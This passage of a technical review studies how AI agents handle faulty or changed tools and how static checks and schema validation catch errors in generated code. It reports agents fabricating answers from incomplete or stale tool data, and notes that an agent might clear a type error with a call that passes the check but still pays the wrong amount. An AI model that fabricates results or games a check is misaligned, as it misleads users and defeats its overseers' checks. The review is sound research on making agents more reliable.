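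Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks the agent's answer against the tools' outputs, mostly with ordinary code, and sends suspicious answers back to the agent for revision. Across all faults, it reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With incomplete data, fabrication fell only to 32.1%. The monitor could confirm that 32,000 was the sum of the rows the agent had received, but it could not detect that half the rows were missing.

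Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed less. But Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning and counted false answers, while Kraishan compared different versions of a model and counted remarks about a tool's result. Neither result justifies choosing a reasoning model to get more careful tool use.

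### Five ways of measuring the same weakness

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. Each fault made a tool return either an error or a wrong value, on either the first call only or every call, which gave four types of fault. The benchmark, ToolMaze, also varies how many other routes to the goal remain open. In some runs, the prompt included a warning that tools might fail and an outline of ways to recover. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the stronger models each completed.

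| Model and prompt | No fault | Error, once | Error, always | Wrong value, once | Wrong value, always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

With the standard prompt, both models failed more than 90% of tasks when a tool returned a wrong value, even though the error would have disappeared on a second call. This temporary fault hurt performance more than a permanent error did.

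Mazumder and Lia got similar results when they tested five agents on 120 scenarios. All five did worst when the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, clearly labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

The next table compares these studies. Each percentage is the share of runs that counted as good under that study's own measure.

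| Study | Good result | Silent fault | After an explicit error | After a silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treats the result as a problem | Wrong value | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agent recovers, having had the warning | Wrong value, once | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Mazumder and Lia | Agent passes a rule written for the fault | Four kinds of bad data | 92.0% | 47.5% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent doesn't fabricate an answer | Incomplete data | 84.7% (permission denied) | 61.7% |
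| Gupta | Task reaches the right end state | Partial reply | 98.8% (timeout) | 97.5% |

Agents did worse with silent faults in all five tests, but in Gupta's the difference was one run out of 80. Gupta checked only the end state, as Kraishan did when measuring recovery, and the end state doesn't show whether the agent gave the user a false report. The faults also occurred at random, so many runs probably had none. Gupta's simulator includes changed reply formats, but only mixed with other faults, and the two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old.

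The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave a correct answer more often after receiving incomplete data (39.5%) than after being denied permission (6.6%). Incomplete data therefore looks like the milder fault if only correct answers are counted, but it also led to more than twice as many false answers.

The scoring program matters as much as the measure. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the replacement, the error rate rose by 22.0 points when ordinary code checked the calls, the resulting state and the reported values, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models scored the same runs. The panel had only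 a description of the task to compare the answers with, so it accepted plausible temperatures for the wrong city.

Gurram also found that the benchmark's stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 38% of the tasks that code could check. Testers should therefore check each task's expected result before attributing a failure to the agent.

The results are mixed on whether a warning in the prompt helps. It helped greatly in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Kraishan added an instruction asking the Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but it made no difference. They noticed a wrong value in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to invent a value, which reduced fabrication overall but not when data was incomplete.

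Zhu and colleagues' warning may have worked because it was more specific, describing both the failures and what to do about them. But they used it only in runs with a fault, so they did not test whether it causes false alarms when the tools work. An operator who adds such a warning should also test it in the control runs.

### When a reliable tool stops working

The faults so far occurred within a single task, but an agent that has worked with a tool for hours may also have formed a habit. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents had three groups of equivalent scheduling tools, and only one group was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed during a 90-turn session while the tools' descriptions and schemas stayed the same, so the agents could detect the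 change only from whether their calls worked.

At set points, Ye split each session into three copies. In the first, the current group stayed reliable, as a control. In the second, an earlier group became reliable again, and in the third, a new group became reliable for the first time. The table shows the percentage of turns in which the agent completed the task after the first split, over 16 sessions per model.

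| Model | No change | Return to an earlier group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

All four models did worst when the reliable group was one that had never worked before. Gemini missed a fifth of the turns even in the control, where nothing had changed, so its misses in the other conditions shouldn't all be attributed to the change.

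GPT-5.5 did well largely because it kept calling several groups at once. After the change to a new group, only about a quarter of its calls went to the reliable one. Ye's stricter measure takes this into account:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Here s₁ is the share of calls that went to the reliable group after the first change, s₂ the share after the second, and so on. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14 on this measure, below DeepSeek's 0.38, although it completed more tasks. It is sensible for an agent to try several tools when reading a calendar, but an agent that tried three payment tools could pay the same invoice three times.

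Telling the models to reuse the last tool that worked, and to switch after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.86 and DeepSeek's to 0.74. The two weaker models hardly improved. The instruction helps only if the agent finds out that a call has failed, so it would not help with change B.

### What happens when real servers change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) began *MCPEvol-Bench* by measuring how servers that use the Model Context Protocol change. They tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, and the share available fell from 72.7% at the start to 52.0% by week 12. They also compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers that users install themselves. By the latest version, 32.5% of a server's original tools had changed and 22.1% had gone.

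New tool descriptions and new tools were the most common changes in the installed servers. In the remote ones, providers more often changed a parameter's description or added an optional parameter. Most of these changes would not cause errors for an existing caller. The census missed changes that leave a tool's definition untouched, as change B can.

Old server versions often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated updates. They derived 11 kinds of change from the census and had Claude Opus 4.5 apply them to the source code of 123 working servers, one change per round. They told it to keep existing functions intact. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. Another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored each run from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled its task.

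| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 |

GPT-5.4's average score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, which is about one point out of ten for each. Because these are changes in an average score, they don't mean that one task in seven failed. Llama's score didn't fall, but it started so low that this isn't a sign of adaptability.

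The kinds of change had very different effects on the three strongest models:

| Kind of change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and revise related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Revise a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its main function to another | −0.13 |
| Remove parameters of little use | +0.08 |
| Replace a tool with a new version | +0.10 |
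| Add optional parameters | Negative |
| Change limits, types or which parameters are required | Negative |
| Change parameters and revise the tool's description | Negative |
| Revise parameter descriptions | Negative |
| Revise tool and parameter descriptions | Negative |

These effects are rough, because a server often went through several changes and Liu and colleagues divided the total effect equally among them.

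Removing a tool did little harm because another tool took over its main function and the agent had fewer tools to choose from. In Kraishan's test, by contrast, the task needed the missing tool. An operator should therefore check whether a remaining tool can perform the removed tool's function, since the number of tools removed doesn't show this.

A better description can also mislead an agent. One task asked for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, the agent passed the city names to the ticket tool and received all the trains between the two cities. The new description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes and searched for trains between only two stations, and its score fell from the maximum to 5.

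Such failures are hard to catch with a validator. Planning errors and misinterpreted results each increased by about 35%, but invalid calls and unsuitable tool choices did not increase significantly.

Liu and colleagues checked in several ways whether the simulated updates were realistic. They had a language model write test cases for the altered tools, and used three other models to compare the code changes with real updates. The simulated changes resembled real ones much more than randomly paired updates did. In the comparisons made with two of the three models, they resembled real changes more than successive real changes resembled each other. This is evidence that the edits look realistic, but similar code changes may not affect an agent in similar ways.

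The most direct check used 50 real older versions of servers and 86 tasks. Compared with their scores on the current versions, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower, Claude Sonnet 4.6 11.7% lower and Claude Opus 4.6 4.1% lower. These drops are close to those from simulated changes, but the test went from newer versions to older ones, the reverse of an update. If the tasks suited the current versions, part of the drop may come from features that the older versions lacked.

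Human experts also ranked runs from the three stages, and their rankings correlated fairly well (0.73 to 0.85) with those of the language models that did the scoring.

The agents in this benchmark started each run with the definitions of the version in use and no experience of the previous one. The results therefore show that the updated servers were harder to use, not that the agents were repeating old habits. Agents with stored notes about the old version might do worse, but adding a memory component to GPT-5.4 raised its score on the most heavily changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71.

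The most capable agents in these tests used models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the strongest available. Higher scores on ordinary tasks are only weak evidence that a newer model handles faults better. Among the six open models Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery.

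### Ruling out mere unfamiliarity

An agent may do worse after a change simply because the text it reads looks different. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues measured this effect in programming (*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, 2026). They rewrote the code of software projects without changing what it did, for example by renaming local variables, swapping the branches of a condition or inserting code that never runs. Two agent programs, each with four models, then tried to fix 54 reported bugs in both the original and the rewritten projects.

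The share of bugs fixed fell by up to 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The agents also used up to 9.9% more steps. No model was the most robust with both agent programs, so an operator should test the combination they use.

Some of the inserted code contained decoys, such as an unused function named after something in the bug report, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), more extensive rewriting lowered success by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra ones were for exploring the project and finding the right place to edit, rather than for editing or testing.

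These figures come from code, so we can't subtract them from the drops that Liu and colleagues measured with tools. They do suggest that a test of a changed tool needs two controls whenever the tool's text changes. If the provider announces change B in a new description of `transfer`, the tester can compare the original description, a reworded one that still gives the amount in dollars, and the new one in cents. If the agent does worse with both the reworded description and the new one, the wording (covered in the section on typed tool definitions) is at least part of the problem. If it does worse only with the version in cents, it is probably failing to apply the new unit.

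## Checking generated code before it runs

Testing an agent takes many runs, and for a tool like `transfer` it also takes a simulated bank. If the agent writes a program, analysing the code before running it can find some of its mistakes with less effort. Programmers have used such static checks for decades. Some are part of the compiler, while others look for particular misuses of a library. These checks apply only to written code, so a structured tool call gets a simpler check against its schema, which the next section covers.

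### Detectors that learn from common usage

A misuse detector needs a description of correct API usage. Most of the detectors that Amann and colleagues surveyed derive one from existing code. They treat common usage as correct and report code that deviates from it.

DMMC, a detector for Java, does this with simple arithmetic. For each object in a program, it lists the methods that the code calls on that object. It then compares the list with those for other objects of the same type:

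strangeness = 1 − E / (E + A)

E is the number of usages with exactly the same list, including the usage itself, and A is the number with one additional method. DMMC reports any usage that scores above 0.97.

Suppose a company's Java code pays invoices in 100 places, using an object with the methods `transfer` and `confirm`. Just after change C, a programmer adds the missing `confirm` in one place. Each of the 99 old usages has an E of 99 and an A of 1, so it scores 0.01 and DMMC doesn't report it. Later, when programmers have corrected 99 places, the one they forgot scores 0.99 and DMMC reports it. Such a detector can help at the end of a migration, when most of the code is right, but not at the beginning.

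Other detectors record more detail. Jadet and Tikanga record the order of calls, and GrouMiner builds a graph of the calls, branches and loops in each usage. All 12 detectors in the survey can find some missing calls. Only four can find missing value checks, although missing conditions are the largest class of misuse in Amann and colleagues' collection.

### How well the detectors work

Amann and colleagues ran four of the detectors on the same Java code in three experiments:

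1. To measure precision, the share of reports that are real misuses, two reviewers independently examined each detector's 20 highest-ranked reports for each of five projects.
2. To measure recall, the share of misuses that a detector finds, under ideal conditions, they used 64 known misuses. For each one, they gave the detector 50 copies of the correct usage to learn from.
3. To measure recall in practice, they used 53 misuses in real projects and let the detectors learn only from the project they were checking.

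| Detector | Precision | Recall, correct usage supplied | Recall in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jadet | 10.3% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GrouMiner | 0.0% | 48.4% | 0.0% |
| DMMC | 9.9% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Tikanga | 11.4% | 20.3% | 13.2% |

At least 88% of each API-misuse detector's top reports were false alarms. The detector GrouMiner found almost half of the misuses when it was given 50 correct examples, but none when it had to find examples itself.

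Even the last column overstates the detectors' performance, because the 53 misuses include 14 that the detectors themselves had found in the first experiment. Of the 39 that were known beforehand, DMMC found two and the other three detectors found none. DMMC ranked those two 309th and 613th, where a programmer is unlikely to look.

Amann and colleagues examined what caused the 213 false alarms. The most common cause, with 73 cases, was code that was unusual but correct. For example, programs usually call a Java map entry's `getKey` and `getValue` methods together, so the detectors reported code that called only one, although the contract doesn't require both. In another 41 cases, the programmer had used a correct alternative, such as checking that a list isn't empty instead of checking that its iterator has a next element. Errors in the analysis caused another 51, for instance when the supposedly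 missing call was in a helper function.

Rare use is therefore weak evidence of wrong use. The detectors in this comparison are old, and newer ones may rank their reports better, but any method that relies on frequency has the same problem.

Amann and colleagues didn't test new or private APIs, but their results suggest that the detectors may have too few examples to check them. Jadet and Tikanga need 20 similar usages to recognise a pattern, and GrouMiner needs six. If a company calls its private payment library in only five places, none of the three would have a pattern to compare those calls with. They would report nothing, and someone might mistake that for approval. Searching public code for examples would help with a popular library but not with a private one.

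The problem could be worse if an agent wrote most of the calls. If the agent left out `confirm` every time, the omission would be the most common usage, and a detector would learn the mistake as the rule.

### Rules that somebody writes down

The other family of detectors checks code against written rules, so it needs no examples. CrySL is a language for such rules, designed for Java's cryptography libraries. A CrySL rule can list the permitted values of a parameter and the order in which a program must call a class's methods. For the payment service after change C, with an invented Java class, a rule might look like this:

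```
SPEC PaymentClient

OBJECTS
  java.lang.String account;
  double amount;
  java.lang.String id;

EVENTS
  t: id = transfer(account, amount);
  c: confirm(id);

ORDER
  (t, c)*
```

The EVENTS section gives each call a short label. In the last line, the comma means "followed by" and the star means "any number of times", so after every `transfer`, the program must call `confirm` before it calls `transfer` again or stops using the object. A checker follows each `PaymentClient` object along the possible paths through the program. If an old program calls `transfer` without then calling `confirm`, the pattern is incomplete and the checker reports it.

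This check works on the day of the change, when all existing code is still wrong. It also works if the program calls `confirm` on one branch but not on another, which an ordinary test might not reach. But it can raise a false alarm if a different program confirms the payments each evening, because the program being checked contains only half of the sequence.

Somebody has to write the rule and keep it up to date. Because hand-written rules take a lot of work to maintain, Amann and colleagues studied detectors that learn their own. For a payment API with two methods, the rule is only a few lines long, and the provider already knows what changed. An agent could also draft the rule from the release notes, but if it misreads them, it will probably make the same mistake in both the rule and the program.

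### Rules taken from the documentation

Software can also extract simple rules from official documentation. For *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) built a table of every public class, method and constant in the Android documentation, including inherited methods. Their tool works through each chain of calls from left to right, determines the type of the object at each step, and reports any method the type doesn't have.

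The test covered 51 cases in which a program had to switch from a deprecated Android method to its replacement. In one case, the old method for choosing an audio stream took a single number, while the new one took an object built in several steps. The model named the right replacement but used a constant that doesn't exist, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, and called a method that belongs to a different class.

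Two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, wrote the new code. Every program the tool reported contained an invented element. Of the programs that had such elements, the tool found 73% of those written by Qwen2.5 and 90% of those written by Codestral. GPT-5-mini, which checked the same code without the table, found 67% and 56%, and many of its reports were wrong.

The tool can't detect when a program calls a method that exists but does the wrong thing. Of the 32 faulty programs Qwen2.5 wrote, 26 contained an invented element, as did 21 of Codestral's 36. Given its recall figures, the tool would catch about 19 faulty programs from each model, or a little over half. The trial was small, but it shows that a check can be useful for a new API before anyone has used it.

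### Type checkers on model-written Python

Python doesn't require a program to declare the types of its variables, but general tools such as mypy and Pyright can check types before the program runs. Mypy relies mainly on declared types, while Pyright infers more types from the code. Both read files called stubs, which describe a library's functions and their parameters.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested both tools on programs that six language models wrote for three sets of tasks that require libraries. They also built a third check, a grammar extracted automatically from the libraries' documentation. After `np.`, for example, the grammar allows only names that the numerical library NumPy contains.

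According to the paper's summary, 8.1% to 40% of responses used a library feature that doesn't exist. The detailed results give lower rates, 5.4% to 22.2%, for the three small models. All six models are old or small, so neither range describes a current agent.

Some of these features used to exist. One program called `tf.Session()`, which was part of TensorFlow 1 but is missing from version 2. Another imported `joblib` from its former location in scikit-learn. A type checker reports removed functions as well as invented ones, so it is a reasonable first check after a library upgrade.

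The summary reports that the tools found 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of the non-existent features. Results varied widely with the model and the tasks:

| Check | Share of all errors found | Share of non-existent features found |
|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 16–82% | 14–85% |
| Mypy | 4–81% | 3–70% |
| Extracted grammar | 4–22% | 6–20% |

Pyright was usually the best of the three, but it also flagged many programs that had no error. In BigCodeBench, the largest task set, only 34% of the GPT-4 programs it flagged were faulty. An agent that tried to fix every flagged program would often change working code.

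The grammar missed so much partly because it recognises a library only by its name or usual abbreviation. If a program imports `CountVectorizer` from scikit-learn and then calls it directly with an invented parameter, the grammar accepts the call because the library's name doesn't appear in it.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 600 of the programs with non-existent features to find out how much such tools could improve. They recorded whether mypy or Pyright had flagged each program, whether the reason given was correct, and whether any static check could have found the fault.

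| Task set | Reported | Reported for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is an upper limit, and today's tools are far below it. Much of the gap comes from the difficulty of tracking values through a program. In the data-analysis library pandas, averaging one column of a table can produce a different type from averaging two, and a tool that doesn't track the type can't check the next call. Stubs also leave out details, for example that NumPy's function for random choices accepts a list of numbers but not a list of pairs.

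Some faults lie beyond the ceiling because they depend on information missing from the code. A table column may mix numbers and words, or a filter may leave the table empty, and neither can be detected without the data. The request may also be unclear. Some tasks mentioned a "dataset" without specifying which of two types, so the model had to guess. The rest are errors in the tests themselves. Unclear tasks and faulty tests are more common in Odex and BigCodeBench than in DS-1000, which partly explains their lower ceilings. The ceiling might therefore be higher in a project with clear requirements.

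Finding a fault doesn't guarantee a good repair. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini fix faulty programs, with or without the tools' reports. On DS-1000, the share of Gemma 2 2B's programs that ran rose from 47.2% to 57.8% when o3-mini had Pyright's reports, and to 77.9% when it didn't. Only 7.6% of the programs were correct with the reports, and 9.7% without them. Some repairs may therefore have turned explicit failures into silent ones, where the program runs but gives a wrong result.

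### Preventing type errors while the model writes

The checks so far examine a finished program. Constrained decoding works while the model is still writing, and blocks anything that would make the program invalid. Most earlier versions enforced only syntax, such as matching brackets. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) extended it to type errors, which made up about 94% of the compile errors in their tests.

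Their method produces a program one token at a time:

1. The software draws the next token according to the model's probabilities.
2. A checker determines whether the program so far, with this token added, could still become a complete program without type errors.
3. If it could, the token stays and the process returns to step 1. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.
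4. The model may end the program only when it is complete and valid.

An ordinary compiler can't perform step 2, because it only accepts complete programs. Mündler and colleagues therefore wrote their own checker for a large part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In one test, CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number, but `parseInt` takes a string. Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The checker rejected this continuation, searched for ways to get a string from a number, and allowed `.toString()`. The model then completed the program correctly.

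Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Compile errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, both when the models wrote new programs and when they translated Python into TypeScript. The share of correct programs rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for new programs. For instance, Gemma 2 27B's share rose from 69.5% to 71.2% on HumanEval. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

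If the checker uses the declarations from the API's new version, the model can't write the name of a removed function, however often that name appeared in its training data. But an operator can use this method only with access to the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models generally don't give.

### Why constraints can make programs worse

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker with the same six models and got the opposite result. They repeated each test ten times at three settings of randomness. Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. These are the percentages of correct HumanEval programs at the lowest randomness:

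| Model | With type constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0 | 74.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5 | 50.3 |

They say this happens because the checker is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some valid TypeScript. For example, it rejects calls to functions defined later in the program, although TypeScript allows them. The checker would have rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled.

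When the checker blocks a valid choice, the model has to continue with one to which it gave a low probability. In one task, Gemma had written `is`, the start of a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later. The checker rejected the rest of the name, so Gemma completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time.

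Biagiola and colleagues tested this explanation with TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete grammar. They then made the grammar incomplete by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows how often the output matched the reference file exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | Space forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
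| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a lot but didn't help the strongest. Forbidding one space that doesn't affect a file's meaning almost completely disabled the strongest model. Forbidding comments did no such harm, so the effect depends on how much a model relies on what the checker rejects.

The two papers also treated programs that compiled without constraints differently, which probably explains part of their disagreement. Mündler and colleagues kept those programs and applied constraints only to the others, so their incomplete checker could never break a valid program. They did this to estimate the effect of a checker that covers all of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues applied constraints to every program.

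An operator can copy the first arrangement by letting the model write freely, running the real compiler, and using constraints only if the program fails. Even then, the `isNaN` case is a reason for caution when an API has changed. If a provider has removed a function, an unconstrained model calls it and gets an error, but a constrained model has to choose another name. If it chooses a real but unsuitable function, the program fails silently.

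### Returning compiler errors to the model

A simpler method is to run the compiler and give its error messages to the model, which corrects the program. Coding agents commonly do this after finishing a file. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do it while the model is still writing, using Rust, a language with especially strict compile-time rules.

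The software takes the unfinished program, closes any open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. The ordinary Rust compiler can then check the result. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the software stops the model and shows it the unfinished code with the error message. Unlike constrained decoding, this lets the model revise what it has already written and works with closed models.

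One of the two test sets, UpdatedAPI, is directly about changed APIs. In each task, the model writes a small command-line program that needs a recently updated library function. The next table compares three ways of working for four of the seven models. Each cell gives the percentage of programs with compile errors, followed by the percentage that passed the tests.

| Model | No feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during and after writing |
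|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7 / 43.3 | 6.7 / 85.0 | 0.0 / 86.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 65.0 / 35.0 | 13.3 / 75.0 | 3.3 / 80.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0 / 20.0 | 45.0 / 53.3 | 16.7 / 71.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 90.0 / 10.0 | 43.3 / 48.3 | 43.3 / 41.7 |

Without feedback, even Opus 4.8, a strong model from 2026, wrote code that didn't compile in half of the cases. Ordinary feedback, given after the code was written, brought most of the improvement. Earlier feedback helped GLM considerably, made little difference to Opus, and may have harmed the smallest model, which often repeated the same faulty beginning.

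Early feedback also added less time on average, 135 seconds instead of 233, because the models wasted less effort on programs that couldn't compile. In a separate measurement, the method reported half of the errors within three lines of their source, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only on the finished file. The errors that took longest to report were mostly missing functions and unresolved names, because a program may still define these later. A call to a removed library function may therefore also be reported late.

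When Opus 4.8 received feedback while writing, all of its programs compiled, but 13.3% still failed the tests. The compiler reported no remaining errors in those programs, so only tests could reveal what was wrong with them.

### Choosing a check

The best choice depends on the language and on what changed:

| Check | Where it fits | Removed or renamed element (as in change A) | New required call (change C) | New unit (change B) |
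|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, with errors returned to the model | Rust, Java, TypeScript | Yes | Only if a type changes too | No |
| Pyright or mypy | Python | Often | Only if a type changes too | No |
| Table from the documentation | APIs with complete reference documentation | Yes, if the name no longer exists | No | No |
| Written order rule | Java with CrySL, or a similar checker | If a rule covers it | Yes | No |
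| Detector that learns from usage | Popular APIs | Unreliable | Late in a migration | No |

Whether renaming a parameter breaks a call also depends on how the call passes its values. Java and Rust match arguments to parameters by position, so renaming `amount` to `sum` breaks nothing. In Python, the call `transfer("ACME", amount=250)` uses the old name, which Pyright can report. Plain JavaScript has no such compiler check, so a project that depends on a changing API has a good reason to add types.

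All of these checks need information about the library version that will run. If the stubs describe an older version, Pyright accepts the old call and flags the correct new one as an error, and an agent that trusts the report will undo its own correct work.

The provider can make change C detectable at compile time by changing the return type of `transfer`. If `transfer` used to return a `Receipt` and now returns a `PendingPayment`, any program that uses the result as a receipt no longer compiles. A program that ignores the result still compiles, although Rust can warn about the ignored value if the provider marks the type `#[must_use]`.

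### Why change B passes every check

After change B, the call `transfer("ACME", 250)` has the right name, number of arguments and argument types. The function is in the documentation, so a table of valid names contains it. The order of calls hasn't changed. The detectors that Amann and colleagues tested don't record the values of arguments, so they can't distinguish dollars from cents.

A written rule about values wouldn't help much either. It could forbid amounts below 100 cents, but 250 cents is an ordinary payment. Whether that amount is wrong depends on the invoice, which isn't in the code.

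The provider can put the unit into the type, however. In Python, this takes one extra line:

```python
Cents = NewType("Cents", int)

def transfer(account: str, amount: Cents) -> str: ...

transfer("ACME", 250)            # mypy and Pyright report this call
transfer("ACME", Cents(250))     # accepted, pays 2.50 dollars
transfer("ACME", Cents(25000))   # accepted, pays 250 dollars
```

This turns change B into a signature change, so a type checker now reports every old call. The report doesn't ensure the right correction. The quickest way for an agent to clear it is to write the second call, which passes the type check but still pays a hundredth of the invoice.

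## Typed tool definitions and repair of rejected calls

Checking a structured tool call against the tool's schema can catch some of the mistakes a compiler would catch in code. Experiments with programmers suggest how much declared types help and which mistakes they miss.

### What types do for programmers

In *How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (2014), Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues gave 25 students an unfamiliar API for a delivery service. Each student had to write a program that arranges the delivery of a kitchen from the nearest suitable shop. They all used Dart, where declaring types is optional. About half saw an API with declared types, and about half of each group also received six text files with explanations and example code. The table shows the average time in minutes until the program passed its tests.

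| | With documentation | Without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Types declared | 64 | 118 |
| No types | 137 | 146 |

Types saved 15 to 89 minutes (95% confidence interval), probably because they show which kind of object a method needs. The effect of documentation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075), partly because students spent 12 to 22 minutes reading it. Excluding reading time, documentation saved 14 to 90 minutes. Reading time should matter less for an agent, which reads a few pages in seconds.

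The table also suggests that types and documentation work best together, as the paper concludes. But with six or seven students in each group, that combined effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Types help with only some kinds of mistakes. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) had 33 people, mostly students, complete nine tasks in both Java and Groovy, a similar language used here without declared types. Participants were faster in Java on four of the five tasks that involved finding unfamiliar classes, and on both tasks that involved fixing a type error. On one of the type-error tasks, the median time was 116 seconds with types and 750 without.

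Types made no clear difference in the two tasks with semantic errors, where the program was well typed but did the wrong thing. One program lacked a method call, as an old caller of `transfer` does after change C. The other used the wrong object, which had a compatible interface, much as a dollar amount fits a field meant for cents. In both tasks, people were faster in whichever language they used second, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from types.

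Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, estimated how many bugs type checking would have caught in JavaScript projects. They drew 400 fixed bugs at random from GitHub, went back to the code just before each fix and added type declarations around the faulty lines. The type checkers Flow and TypeScript each detected 60 of the bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%).

This probably underestimates what types can do, because the sample contains only bugs that developers had already committed to a public project. Types would also have caught mistakes that the developers corrected before committing. Of the bugs that neither checker detected, 78% were failures to do what the specification required. The second most common single category was text with the wrong content, such as an incorrect web address.

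Stricter types catch more bugs. TypeScript 2.0, which can check for values that may be empty, detected 22 more of the bugs than version 1.8. Tool schemas can be made stricter in a similar way. For example, a currency field that accepts only a list of allowed values rejects misspelt currencies, which a field with the type "string" would accept.

### How software checks a tool call

A typical check has four steps:

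1. The model outputs a tool name and a set of arguments in JSON.
2. The validator looks up the name in the current list of tools.
3. It checks that every required field is present, that each value has the declared type, and that values stay within any stated limits.
4. If a check fails, the tool doesn't run. The software returns an error to the model, which can then make a corrected call.

After change A, the validator rejects this call because the parameter is now named `sum`:

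```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": { "account": "ACME", "amount": 250 }
}
```

The error could simply read "invalid call", but the model would then have to guess what was wrong. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, describe structured errors that give the location of the faulty field, the expected type, any allowed values or limits, and a short hint. For this call, the error might be:

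```json
{
  "tool": "transfer",
  "problems": [
    {
      "path": "$.sum",
      "problem": "required field is missing",
      "expected": "number"
    },
    {
      "path": "$.amount",
      "problem": "unknown field",
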